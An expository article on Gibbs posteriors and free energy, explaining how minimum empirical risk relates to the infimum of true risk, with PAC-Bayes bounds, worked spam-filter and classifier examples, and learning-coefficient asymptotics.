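# Gibbs posteriors and free energy: relating the minimum empirical risk to the infimum of true risk

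## Minimum empirical risk, infimum of true risk and why they differ

The minimum empirical risk of a class of hypotheses is the smallest average loss that any member achieves on a given sample of data. The infimum of true risk is the smallest expected loss on new data that members of the class can achieve or approach. Averaged over samples, the minimum empirical risk is never larger than the infimum of true risk, and in a rich class it can be much smaller. A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over the hypotheses whose weights decrease exponentially with loss on the sample. The logarithm of its normalising constant gives what physicists call free energy, which Olivier Catoni proposed in 2007 as a way to relate the two risks.

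### Sample, risk and prior

Supervised learning means learning from examples how to label objects. In *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Alquier (2024) gives the example of spam detection, where the objects are e-mails and the label is 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. The learner first fixes a set Θ of candidate predictors, called the hypothesis class. Each candidate θ is a hypothesis. In a neural network of fixed architecture, θ is the list of weights. A loss function measures the error of each prediction. The usual choice for classification is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. All losses here lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

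The true risk R(θ) is the expected loss of θ on a new data point. Nobody can compute it in practice, because nobody knows the distribution of next year's e-mails. What the learner does have is a sample of n labelled points, independent draws from that unknown distribution, and hence the empirical risk:

r(θ) = (1/n) × (sum of the losses of θ on the n sample points).

For any hypothesis θ fixed in advance, the expectation of r(θ) over samples is R(θ). Empirical risk minimisation picks the hypothesis θ̂ with the smallest r, in the hope that its R is also small.

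For a hypothesis chosen before anyone looks at the data, Alquier derives from Hoeffding's inequality that R(θ) exceeds r(θ) by more than √(log(1/δ)/2n) with probability at most δ. This doesn't cover θ̂, which depends on the data. If the class has M members, adding up their failure probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R(θ) exceeds r(θ) by at most √(log(M/δ)/2n) for every member at once, including θ̂. The extra log M appears because each member is another chance for the empirical risk to fall far below the true risk by luck.

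An infinite class makes log M useless. PAC-Bayes bounds, the family of results to which Catoni's work belongs, replace it with something finite. They start from a prior π, a probability distribution over Θ that the learner fixes before seeing the sample, and they measure how far a data-dependent distribution ρ departs from it by the relative entropy

KL(ρ, π) = expected value under ρ of log(dρ/dπ).

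KL(ρ, π) is zero when ρ = π and positive otherwise. If π is uniform over M hypotheses and ρ puts all its mass on one of them, then KL(ρ, π) = log M, so the earlier log M penalty is a special case.

The prior also determines what "minimum" means. Here r_min is the smallest empirical risk in the class and R_inf is the greatest lower bound of the true risk, both ignoring any set of hypotheses to which π gives no mass. This changes nothing in a finite class where every member has positive prior probability, but it matters in a continuous class, where a single hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly doesn't affect r_min unless the prior gives some weight to its neighbourhood.

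### Three numbers

A learner who reports the best score on a sample has three different quantities in play: r_min, which is the score itself; R_inf, which is the best the class could do; and R(θ̂), the true risk of the hypothesis actually picked. It is easy to slide from one to another. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, keep them apart for randomised experiments in which a firm deploys whichever treatment scored highest, and their identity carries over to losses with the signs reversed:

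R(θ̂) − r_min = [R_inf − r_min] + [R(θ̂) − R_inf].

The left side, which Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse, is how much worse the picked hypothesis performs in general than it did on the sample. The first bracket is the global winner's curse, the difference between the best score and the best true value. The second is regret, the extra true risk from picking the wrong hypothesis. In their simulations, corrections that worked well for one of these quantities could work badly for another.

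The relation between the minimum empirical risk and the infimum of true risk concerns only the first bracket. Practitioners usually care more about R(θ̂), and a bound on the first bracket does not directly bound the regret.

### Why the best score is too good

The inequality E r_min ≤ R_inf, where E is the expectation over samples, takes three steps.

1. On every sample, r_min ≤ r(θ) for all θ outside a set of prior mass zero. That is the definition of r_min.
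2. Take the expectation over samples on both sides. Since E r(θ) = R(θ), this gives E r_min ≤ R(θ), again for all θ outside a set of prior mass zero (Fubini's theorem covers the exchange of "almost every sample" and "almost every hypothesis").
3. So E r_min is a lower bound for the true risk over the class. R_inf is the greatest such lower bound, hence E r_min ≤ R_inf.

The minimum of averages is at least the average of minima, because R_inf requires one hypothesis for all samples, whereas r_min allows a different one for each sample. Researchers in stochastic optimisation call this the downward bias of sample average approximation, which replaces an expectation with a sample mean and optimises that. Dentcheva and Lin (2021), in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, derive the result in one line and then look for smoother estimators with less bias.

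The inequality holds in expectation but can fail on a single sample. If the class contains only one hypothesis, r_min is that hypothesis's empirical risk, which exceeds R_inf about half the time.

If some hypothesis θ* attains R_inf, the gap has a useful second form:

R_inf − E r_min = E[r(θ*) − r_min].

This gap is the average amount by which the empirical risk of θ*, the hypothesis with the lowest true risk, exceeds the minimum empirical risk. It is positive unless θ* attains that minimum on almost every sample, since otherwise another hypothesis can have lower empirical risk by chance.

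For any fixed θ, r(θ) is an unbiased estimate of R(θ), but choosing the θ with the lowest r(θ) favours hypotheses whose sampling error happened to be negative. Catoni (2007) notes in the introduction to *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that R(θ̂) is not the expectation of r(θ̂), because θ̂ depends on the sample.

Selection measurably inflates the top scores in public rankings of language models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a snapshot of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. The two tied leaders each solved 79.2% of the tasks, so r_min = 0.208. By resampling the tasks and re-ranking the models, the researchers estimated that selection had inflated this score by 0.9 percentage points. Of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. They also tested the correction for this inflation on 14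 benchmarks, ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error of the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These figures concern R(θ̂) − r_min, since held-out tasks estimate the true score of the chosen model, not that of the best one.

More data shrinks the gap, or at least never widens it. Draw n + 1 points and, for each i, compute the empirical risk with point i left out. The average of these n + 1 leave-one-out risks is the empirical risk on the full sample, so the full-sample minimum is at least the average of the leave-one-out minima. Taking expectations, E r_min for n + 1 points is at least E r_min for n points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, saw a fall of this kind in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scores better on a small evaluation set.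 The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the evaluation set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. (Their loops reuse the same items round after round, so the leave-one-out argument doesn't strictly apply to them.)

The gap goes to zero as n grows if the class is finite, but not for every class. If the labels are coin flips, every hypothesis has true risk 1/2. If the class can also reproduce any labelling of n points, with some prior mass on each perfect fit, then r_min = 0 and the gap is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 as n grows for as long as the class can reproduce every labelling.

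### A thousand equally good classifiers

Suppose a class contains 1,000 classifiers with independent errors, each with true risk exactly 0.2, and the sample has n = 1,000 points. The infimum of true risk over the class is then R_inf = 0.2.

The number of errors each classifier makes on the sample is binomial with mean 200. Its empirical risk therefore has standard deviation √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000) ≈ 0.0126. The smallest of 1,000 such numbers lies well below the mean, and the normal approximation tells how far. The expected maximum of 1,000 independent standard normal draws is about 3.24, by a formula of Elfving's that the web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* sets out; by symmetry the expected minimum is −3.24. So

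E r_min ≈ 0.2 − 3.24 × 0.0126 ≈ 0.16.

The winner makes about 160 errors on the sample and will go on to make 200 per thousand afterwards.

Textbooks often replace the expected maximum, 3.24, with its upper bound √(2 log M), which is 3.72 for M = 1,000 and would put the minimum at about 0.153. Hu and Tang warn that this approximation holds only for large numbers of candidates. For four candidates it gives 1.67 when the correct value is 1.03, and even for a thousand it is about 15% too high.

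Because all the classifiers are equally good, regret is zero here and R(θ̂) coincides with R_inf. The three numbers all differ if one classifier has a true risk of 0.19 and the other 999 stay at 0.2. The better classifier's advantage is less than one standard deviation of the empirical risk, and with 999 others to beat, it has the lowest empirical risk in only about one sample in a hundred. So R_inf is 0.19, E r_min is still about 0.16, and the picked hypothesis has an expected true risk of almost exactly 0.2. Of the total disappointment of 0.04, about 0.03 is the gap between the minima and 0.01 is regret.

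The example unrealistically assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same hard cases, and errors that all candidates share don't affect their ranking. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate the effect of this correlation when a company privately tests several variants of a model and submits the best. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 correlated variants require the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. In the normal approximation, if every pair of classifiers has correlation c, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − c). With c = 0.9, the thousand classifiers would have a gap of about 0.013 instead of 0.041.

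This probably explains much of why the inflation on SWE-bench Verified is only 0.9 points. On 500 tasks, 173 independent and equally good models would have produced an inflation of almost 5 points. The actual models presumably fail many of the same tasks, and most are too weak to compete for first place.

### What a two-sided answer would look like

To relate the two minima quantitatively is to find numbers L and U with

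L ≤ R_inf − E r_min ≤ U,

both computable from a description of the problem: the sample size, the prior, the noise in the losses, the way the hypotheses' errors depend on each other. The three-step proof supplies L = 0 for free.

An upper bound isn't hard to get for a finite class. R_inf is at most R(θ̂), so the bound that Alquier proves for the empirical risk minimiser also limits R_inf − r_min: with probability at least 1 − δ it is no more than √(log(M/δ)/2n). For the thousand classifiers and δ = 0.05 this comes to 0.070. The actual gap is about 0.041, so a bound that uses only M and n is off by less than a factor of two. (It is a statement about most samples rather than about the expectation, but in this example r_min varies little from sample to sample.)

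The lower bound is the difficult part. If the thousand independent classifiers are replaced by a thousand copies of one classifier, M, n and every true risk stay the same and the upper bound is still 0.070, but the gap is exactly zero. So a positive lower bound L cannot be derived from M, n and the true risks alone. The classifiers' errors must differ enough for one classifier to beat the others on the sample by chance. Enough hypotheses must also have true risk close to the best. If 999 of the thousand had true risk 0.5, independence would hardly matter, because none of them would get near 0.2 on a sample of this size.

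### Catoni's proposal

Catoni's monograph, subtitled *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*, lists four ideas behind its approach. The first is to work with probability distributions over hypotheses instead of single estimates, and the second is to measure how strongly such a distribution depends on the sample by its relative entropy to a prior. The fourth, localisation, lets the prior depend on the unknown true risk. The third idea bears on the two minima. Catoni proposes to study how r fluctuates around R through a log-Laplace transform, the logarithm of an average of exponentials of −r multiplied by a large parameter. He notes that this is called free energy in statistical mechanics.

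Energy is a number assigned to each possible state of a system. Here the states are hypotheses, and the energy of a hypothesis is its empirical risk. The system moves further from its lowest-energy states as the temperature rises, and hardly leaves them when the temperature is low. A random energy landscape is an energy function drawn at random, so the location and depth of its minimum vary from draw to draw.

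A sample of data defines such a landscape over the hypothesis class. Montanari (2024), in *Optimization of random cost functions and statistical physics*, notes that the functions minimised in high-dimensional statistics and machine learning are often random in this sense, and that physicists call a global minimiser the ground state. The energy of the ground state, which for a learner is the minimum empirical risk r_min, is one of the first things physicists ask about a landscape, and Ros (2025) includes it in her list of standard questions in *High-dimensional random landscapes*.

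Catoni expects the transform to connect min r with inf R because at low temperature "the system has small fluctuations around its ground state". As stated, this accounts only for min r, since a system at low temperature settles near the minimum of the empirical risk for the given sample. inf R does not depend on the sample. It can enter only when one averages over samples, and the result then depends on whether one takes the logarithm before or after averaging.

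## The Gibbs posterior and its free energy

Take one sample and keep it fixed. The empirical risk r is then an ordinary function on the hypothesis class, and no averaging over samples comes into it. The prior π turns r into a random variable: draw θ from π and look at r(θ). For an inverse temperature β > 0, the partition function is

Z = prior average of exp(−β r(θ)).

Since r lies between 0 and 1, Z lies between exp(−β) and 1. The Gibbs posterior, written π_β here, reweights the prior by the density

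dπ_β/dπ(θ) = exp(−β r(θ))/Z,

and the sample free energy is

F_β = −(1/β) log Z.

If two hypotheses have equal prior mass and their empirical risks differ by 0.01, the one with lower risk gets exp(0.01β) times the weight of the other. That ratio is about 1.1 at β = 10 and 2.7 at β = 100.

As a function of β, log Z is the log-Laplace transform that Catoni proposed to study. Dividing it by −β gives F_β. If every hypothesis had the same empirical risk c, log Z would be −βc and F_β would be c. If the risks differ, F_β is an average of them that lies between r_min and the prior mean of r, because the exponential gives low risks more weight. This weighting gets stronger as β grows. For small β, F_β is roughly the prior mean of r minus β/2 times the prior variance of r.

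### The variational identity

F_β is also the solution of a minimisation problem. Let ρ be any distribution over hypotheses with finite KL(ρ, π), and write ρ(r) for the average empirical risk under ρ.

1. By definition, KL(ρ, π_β) is the average under ρ of log(dρ/dπ_β).
2. This logarithm equals log(dρ/dπ) − log(dπ_β/dπ), and log(dπ_β/dπ) is −β r(θ) − log Z.
3. Averaging under ρ gives KL(ρ, π_β) = KL(ρ, π) + β ρ(r) + log Z.
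4. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

ρ(r) + KL(ρ, π)/β = F_β + KL(ρ, π_β)/β.

On the right, only the last term depends on ρ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = π_β. Hence

F_β = minimum over ρ of [ρ(r) + KL(ρ, π)/β],

and only the Gibbs posterior attains the minimum. (A ρ with infinite KL(ρ, π) makes the bracket infinite, so leaving it out does no harm.) Alquier traces the result to an exercise in a 1959 book by Kullback for finite classes and to Donsker and Varadhan (1976) in general. Catoni states it with the remainder KL(ρ, π_β) included, which is useful because it gives the exact cost of using any other distribution.

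A learner can lower the ρ(r) term in the bracket by moving weight to hypotheses that did well on the sample, but moving away from the prior increases KL(ρ, π), which is weighted by 1/β. In physics, free energy is usually defined as energy minus temperature times entropy. The bracket has the same form, with ρ(r) as the energy, 1/β as the temperature and −KL(ρ, π) as the entropy.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, use a separability requirement to justify penalizing departure from the prior by relative entropy rather than some other measure. Suppose a hypothesis consists of two unrelated choices, the prior treats them as independent, and their losses add. The best ρ should then treat them as independent too. The Gibbs posterior does, because an exponential turns sums into products. Their proof requires the penalty to be additive over such pairs and concludes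 that, within a broad family, only relative entropy qualifies. They overlook KL(π, ρ), with the arguments swapped, which is also additive. But that penalty leads to weights proportional to 1/(constant + risk), which don't factor, so the separability requirement still rules it out.

### Four spam filters

A mail provider tests four spam filters on n = 100 e-mails. Filter A makes 10 errors, B makes 12, C makes 20 and D makes 50, so the minimum empirical risk is r_min = 0.10. The prior gives each filter probability 1/4.

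At β = 10 the factors exp(−10r) are 0.368, 0.301, 0.135 and 0.007. They add up to 0.811, so Z = 0.811/4 = 0.2028 and F_10 = −log(0.2028)/10 = 0.160. Dividing each factor by 0.811 gives the weights. The formula for F_β is undefined at β = 0, but its limit as β → 0 is the prior mean of r.

| | β = 0 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A (r = 0.10) | 0.250 | 0.454 | 0.881 |
| Weight of B (r = 0.12) | 0.250 | 0.371 | 0.119 |
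| Weight of C (r = 0.20) | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.00004 |
| Weight of D (r = 0.50) | 0.250 | 0.008 | below 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Mean empirical risk | 0.230 | 0.127 | 0.102 |
| Relative entropy to the prior | 0 | 0.321 | 1.021 |
| Free energy | 0.230 | 0.160 | 0.113 |

With a uniform prior over four filters, the ordinary entropy of the weights is log 4 minus the relative entropy, which gives 1.386, 1.065 and 0.366. The exponential of this entropy measures how many filters effectively share the weight, and it falls from 4 to 2.9 to 1.4.

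We can check the variational identity by trying other choices of ρ. Putting all the weight on A gives a relative entropy of log 4, so at β = 10 the bracket is 0.10 + 1.386/10 = 0.239. Keeping the prior gives 0.230. Both are well above the Gibbs posterior's 0.160, and at this temperature picking the best filter gives a slightly higher value than ignoring the data. At β = 100 the relative entropy term is ten times smaller, so putting all the weight on A gives 0.114, almost as low as the minimum of 0.113, while the prior still gives 0.230.

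### Free energy as an area

The quantity −log Z is convenient to differentiate in β. Because r is bounded, one may differentiate inside the prior average:

derivative of −log Z = (prior average of r exp(−βr))/Z = π_β(r).

This is the mean empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior. Differentiating once more, by the quotient rule, gives

second derivative of −log Z = −[π_β(r²) − π_β(r)²],

which is minus the variance of the empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior. Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, carry the calculation one step further, to the third central moment. They also show that the mean risk falls strictly as β grows unless almost every hypothesis, as the prior measures it, has the same empirical risk. For the spam filters the variance is 0.0257 at β = 0 and 0.0024 at β = 10, so the mean risk drops steeply at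 first and then levels off.

At β = 0, Z is 1 and −log Z is 0. Integrating the first derivative from there gives

−log Z = ∫₀^β π_γ(r) dγ.

The area under the curve of mean empirical risk against inverse temperature, from 0 to β, is −log Z. F_β is this area divided by β, which is the curve's average height over that range. Since the curve never rises, F_β is at least π_β(r), the height at β, and never increases with β.

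Setting ρ = π_β in the variational identity gives KL(π_β, π) = −log Z − β π_β(r). The term β π_β(r) is the area of a rectangle whose height is the last point of the curve. The relative entropy is therefore the area between the curve and the horizontal line through its end point:

KL(π_β, π) = ∫₀^β [π_γ(r) − π_β(r)] dγ.

For the filters at β = 100, the area under the curve is 11.26 and the rectangle takes up 10.24 of it, leaving 1.02. More than half of this remainder comes from inverse temperatures below 10, where the Gibbs posterior is moving probability away from D and C. At higher β, the curve is nearly flat and adds little to the remainder per unit of β.

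Physicists have long known this integral. Catoni's monograph already contains it for both the true risk and the empirical risk, though Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) write that the literature on generalisation seems to have overlooked it. Their paper, *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, builds bounds for neural networks on the integral.

The integral also helps with computation. Estimating Z directly means drawing hypotheses from the prior and averaging exp(−βr), which fails when good hypotheses are rare. If only one draw in 10²⁰ has low risk, no feasible number of draws will include one, yet these low-risk hypotheses may dominate Z. The integral instead requires the mean risk at a series of temperatures, which is much easier to estimate if one can sample from the Gibbs posterior at each temperature. Gradient descent with added noise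 can do this approximately. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, recall that its continuous-time version, Langevin diffusion, converges under some conditions to a Gibbs distribution. The noise has variance 2/β per unit of time in each direction, so it decreases as the temperature falls.

### Bayesian posteriors, tempered posteriors and point estimates

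The word "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means something narrower. A Bayesian has a model that assigns a probability p(y|x, θ) to each label y given the object x, and updates the prior by multiplying it with the likelihood, the probability of all the observed labels. To get this from a Gibbs posterior, take the log loss −log p(y|x, θ) and set β = n. Then n r(θ) is minus the log-likelihood, exp(−n r(θ)) is the likelihood, and π_n is the Bayesian posterior. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, point out that Z is then the marginal likelihood, the probability that prior and model together gave to the observed labels. Bayesians use it to compare models. By the variational identity, −log Z is n times the average log loss under the posterior plus the relative entropy, so a high marginal likelihood requires both a good fit and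 a posterior not too far from the prior. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) compares this with an early PAC-Bayes bound of McAllester's, which also adds a penalty to the fit but puts the relative entropy under a square root. (The log loss has no upper limit. Germain and colleagues first restrict it to a bounded range and then extend their bounds to some unbounded losses.)

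For other losses, π_β may not represent anyone's beliefs. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) argues that a loss may replace the likelihood in a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi object to calling the result a belief. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior if and only if the loss is minus a log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise they call it a decision posterior, a randomised rule for choosing a hypothesis, with the prior as the default rule. To test whether a loss meets the theorem's condition, one can sum the exponential factor over all possible observations and check whether the total depends on θ.

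The 0–1 loss passes the test. For a given e-mail, each spam filter contributes a factor of 1 for the label it predicts and exp(−β/n) for the other label. The total, 1 + exp(−β/n), is the same for every filter. So the weights in the table are also the posterior probabilities of a Bayesian who thinks that one of the four filters is exactly right and that chance flips each label with probability 1/(1 + exp(β/n)). With n = 100, that probability is 27% at β = 100. A Bayesian who expected 10% of the labels to be wrong would need β ≈ 220. Using the Gibbs posterior doesn't require believing this noise model, and many other losses fail the test. McAlinn and Takanashi's example is the squared loss y²/(2σ²) for an unknown scale σ, which lacks the log σ term of a Gaussian log-likelihood.

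McAlinn and Takanashi show that Z does not measure evidence outside the Bayesian case, because adding a data-only term to the loss changes Z but not the posterior. This can mislead in the filter example, where Z equals 1 at β = 0 and falls as β increases, so comparing temperatures by Z favours β = 0 whatever the data. Dividing Z by (1 + exp(−β/n))ⁿ turns it into a proper marginal likelihood, whose logarithm is −69.3 at β = 0 and −42.6 at β = 100, which reverses the ranking. The problem doesn't affect the relation between free energy and the minimum empirical risk, because adding a constant to every loss shifts F_β and r_min by the same amount.

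A tempered posterior keeps the log loss but sets β = αn with α different from 1. Alquier cites a proof by Grünwald and Van Ommen that a small enough α can restore convergence in some settings where the Bayesian posterior fails to converge. Researchers working on neural networks have more often found it useful to set α above 1. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) studies cold posteriors, which raise both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T with T < 1. The result is a Gibbs posterior with β = n/T and a sharper prior. If the original prior is Gaussian, its mean stays the same and its variance is multiplied by T. Cooling often improves predictions, even though in Bayesian theory T = 1 should be best if the model is right and the computation exact. Cheng and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended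 strongly on the method used to approximate the posterior.

Empirical risk minimisation returns a single hypothesis and has no temperature. A learner who draws from the Gibbs posterior at β = 10 would choose filter A only 45% of the time and accept a mean empirical risk of 0.127 instead of 0.10. Alquier stresses that a poor choice of β makes the Gibbs posterior's predictions worse as well as weakening its PAC-Bayes bound, while for the empirical risk minimiser it only weakens the bound. However, an infinite class may contain no hypothesis of lowest empirical risk, whereas Perlaza and colleagues prove that the Gibbs posterior exists and is unique for every prior distribution and every finite β.

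### What the prior does

The prior determines which hypotheses can receive weight. The prior π and the posterior π_β have the same sets of measure zero at every β, so no sample can give weight to a region that the prior excludes. For the remaining hypotheses, the prior sets a penalty of log(1/π(θ))/β for putting all the weight on a single θ. Since the prior's total mass is 1, lowering this penalty for some hypotheses raises it for others.

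Suppose the mail provider had favoured filter D, with prior mass 0.97, and given the others 0.01 each. At β = 10, D would keep 45% of the weight despite its 50 errors, and the free energy would be 0.423 instead of 0.160. At β = 100, the free energy would be 0.145 instead of 0.113. If a new prior gives every hypothesis at least a fraction c of its old mass, Z is at least c times its old value, so F_β rises by at most log(1/c)/β. Here c = 1/25, and the bound at β = 100 is log(25)/100 = 0.032, which matches the increase.

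The learner also cannot repair a poor prior by using the same sample twice. Perlaza and colleagues show that a second update on that sample, with π_β as the prior and inverse temperature β′, gives exactly the Gibbs posterior for the original prior at inverse temperature β + β′.

The prior can therefore look arbitrary, since two analysts with the same data and different priors will report different free energies, and neither can show that the other is wrong. A Bayesian would answer that the prior records beliefs. PAC-Bayes theory does not need that assumption. Catoni keeps the choice open by "writing inequalities which hold for any choice of π", on the sole condition that π does not depend on the sample. A badly placed prior makes KL(ρ, π) large and the bound weak, but the bound still holds. That is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, though a valid bound of 0.9 on an error rate is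 of little use. The condition is also easier to break than it looks. An analyst who tries ten priors on one sample and reports the best result has let the prior depend on the sample, and must correct the bound for the ten attempts.

Catoni shows that the ideal prior for a bound on expected true risk is the average of the posterior over all possible samples. Any other prior π adds a term, the relative entropy of that average with respect to π. Computing the ideal prior requires knowing the distribution of the data. As one substitute, he suggests writing each real parameter in binary and letting the prior mass fall with the number of digits, so that log(1/π(θ)) is roughly the length of a description of θ. He also reports that critics of the whole approach think elementary union bounds would do as well. He agrees that, with a prior of this kind and a posterior concentrated on one hypothesis,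 union bounds would give the bounds he has proved up to that point. He replies that localisation yields sharper bounds, which he thinks union bounds alone could hardly deliver.

In practice the prior sometimes matters less than this discussion suggests. Cheng and colleagues trained image classifiers on three standard datasets with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on the weights, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. For a given dataset and approximation method, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped. But all four are simple, generic families, and earlier work by Fortuin and colleagues found that priors matched to the network's architecture could improve performance.

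## How the free energy approaches the minimum as temperature falls

For the four spam filters, the free energy falls from 0.230 at β = 0 to 0.113 at β = 100, while the minimum empirical risk is 0.10. The free energy always converges to the minimum as β goes to infinity, and how fast it does so depends on how much prior mass lies on hypotheses whose energy is close to the lowest.

The argument works for any fixed energy function E(θ) on the hypothesis class with values between 0 and 1, such as the empirical risk r for one particular sample, or the true risk R. Z, π_β and F_β are now defined using E, and E_min is the smallest value of E, ignoring sets of prior mass zero. V(η) is the prior mass of the hypotheses with E(θ) ≤ E_min + η.

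### The low-temperature inequality

For every β > 0 and every η ≥ 0 with V(η) > 0,

E_min ≤ F_β ≤ E_min + η + (1/β) log[1/V(η)].

1. Outside a set of prior mass zero, E(θ) ≥ E_min, so exp(−βE(θ)) ≤ exp(−βE_min). Averaging over the prior gives Z ≤ exp(−βE_min), and hence F_β ≥ E_min.
2. Now drop from the prior average every hypothesis with energy above E_min + η. The terms are positive, so the average cannot rise. The remaining hypotheses have total mass V(η), and the exponential is at least exp(−β(E_min + η)) on each of them. So Z ≥ V(η) exp(−β(E_min + η)).
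3. Taking −(1/β) log of both sides gives the upper bound.

The variational identity gives the same bound when ρ is the prior restricted to those remaining hypotheses, because the relative entropy of ρ to the prior is then log[1/V(η)].

Here η can be any positive number, and V(η) is always positive because otherwise E_min would not be the greatest lower bound. Setting η = ε/2 shows that F_β is within ε of E_min whenever β > (2/ε) log[1/V(ε/2)]. So F_β tends to E_min as β grows, even if E is discontinuous, the class is infinite-dimensional, or no hypothesis attains E_min. The limit is r_min for E = r and R_inf for E = R. Relating these two limits requires averaging over samples.

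For the spam filters at β = 10, setting η = 0 gives an upper bound of 0.239. Raising η to 0.02 includes filter B and lowers the bound to 0.189, but raising it enough to include filter C as well increases the bound to 0.229. The actual free energy is 0.160. At β = 100, η = 0 gives the lowest bound.

### Finite classes and smooth minima

With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, V(0) is at least 1/M, so F_β exceeds E_min by at most (log M)/β. For a thousand classifiers, log M is about 6.9, so F_β is within 0.01 of E_min when β = 691. If k of the hypotheses tie for the lowest energy, the bound improves to log(M/k)/β.

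In a continuous class a single hypothesis usually has no prior mass, so η must be positive. Suppose θ consists of d real parameters and E has a single minimiser θ*, in the interior of the parameter space, where the matrix H of second derivatives is positive definite. Near θ*, E looks like a quadratic bowl. The hypotheses within η of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √η, so V(η) ≈ cη^(d/2) for some constant c. The upper bound on F_β − E_min is then about

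η + (1/β)[(d/2) log(1/η) + log(1/c)].

It is smallest at η = d/(2β), where its leading term is (d/2)(log β)/β.

Laplace's method gives the constants as well. For large β, nearly all of the integral of exp(−βE) comes from the neighbourhoods of the minimisers, and, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Laplace method* puts it for one variable, the total is the sum of their contributions. With a single minimiser, one replaces E by its quadratic approximation and the prior density by its value p at θ*. What remains is a Gaussian integral:

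Z ≈ exp(−βE_min) · p · (2π/β)^(d/2) · (det H)^(−1/2),

F_β ≈ E_min + (d/2)(log β)/β + (1/β)[½ log det H − log p − (d/2) log 2π].

(In these two formulas, π is the number 3.14159..., not the prior.) The curvature and the prior density affect only the last term, which shrinks like 1/β. With log loss and β = n, multiplying the middle term by n gives (d/2) log n. This is the penalty for model size in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models.

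For E(θ) = θ² with a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, the free energy at β = 100 is 0.0242. The leading term alone gives 0.0230, and the low-temperature inequality with the best η gives an upper bound of 0.0315.

### The learning coefficient

Laplace's method fails if E is flat to second order in some direction, because det H is then zero and the Gaussian integral diverges. This is normal in neural networks, where many changes to the weights leave the predictions unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular, and Sumio Watanabe showed how to analyze them with algebraic geometry.

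The volume V(η) still shrinks in an orderly way. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state the law for analytic energies, those that a power series represents near each point:

V(η) ≈ c η^λ (log 1/η)^(m−1) as η → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the whole number m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means more volume near the minimum. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits.

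Integration by parts turns this volume into a free energy:

exp(βE_min) Z = β ∫₀^∞ exp(−βη) V(η) dη.

Putting in the law for V makes the right side proportional to β^(−λ)(log β)^(m−1) for large β. Therefore

F_β = E_min + [λ log β − (m − 1) log log β + a bounded term]/β.

A quadratic minimum has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which agrees with Laplace's method. If the energy E is twice differentiable and has an interior minimiser where the prior density is positive, then λ is at most d/2, because E rises no faster than a quadratic near the minimiser. A kink at the minimum can make λ larger. For example, if E = |θ| in one dimension, V(η) is proportional to η, so λ = 1.

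λ also has a definition that makes it easier to calculate. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = prior average of (E(θ) − E_min)^(−z),

which is finite for small z and which analytic continuation extends beyond that range. λ is its smallest pole, and m is the order of that pole. To see why the two definitions agree, suppose V(η) = η^λ for η between 0 and 1. Then ζ(z) is the integral of η^(−z) · λη^(λ−1), which equals λ/(λ − z) and has its pole at λ. In general, according to *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026), the zeta function is a Mellin–Stieltjes transform of the volume. Conventions differ by a factor of two: *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) starts from functions whose squares make up the energy and halves their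 threshold to get λ.

For E = θ² with the uniform prior, ζ(z) is the integral of θ^(−2z) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(1 − 2z). It has a pole of order 1 at z = 1/2. For E = θ₁²θ₂² with two independent uniform parameters, the average factors into two such integrals, so ζ(z) = 1/(1 − 2z)², which has a pole of order 2 at the same point.

The table compares these with an ordinary quadratic bowl in two dimensions, scaled so that E is at most 1. Since E_min = 0 in every row, βF_β is −log Z.

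| Energy | V(η) for small η | λ | m | βF_β at β = 100 | βF_β at β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ² | √η | 1/2 | 1 | 2.42 | 4.73 |
| (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2 | 1.57η | 1 | 1 | 4.15 | 8.76 |
| θ₁²θ₂² | √η (1 + ½ log(1/η)) | 1/2 | 2 | 1.23 | 3.01 |

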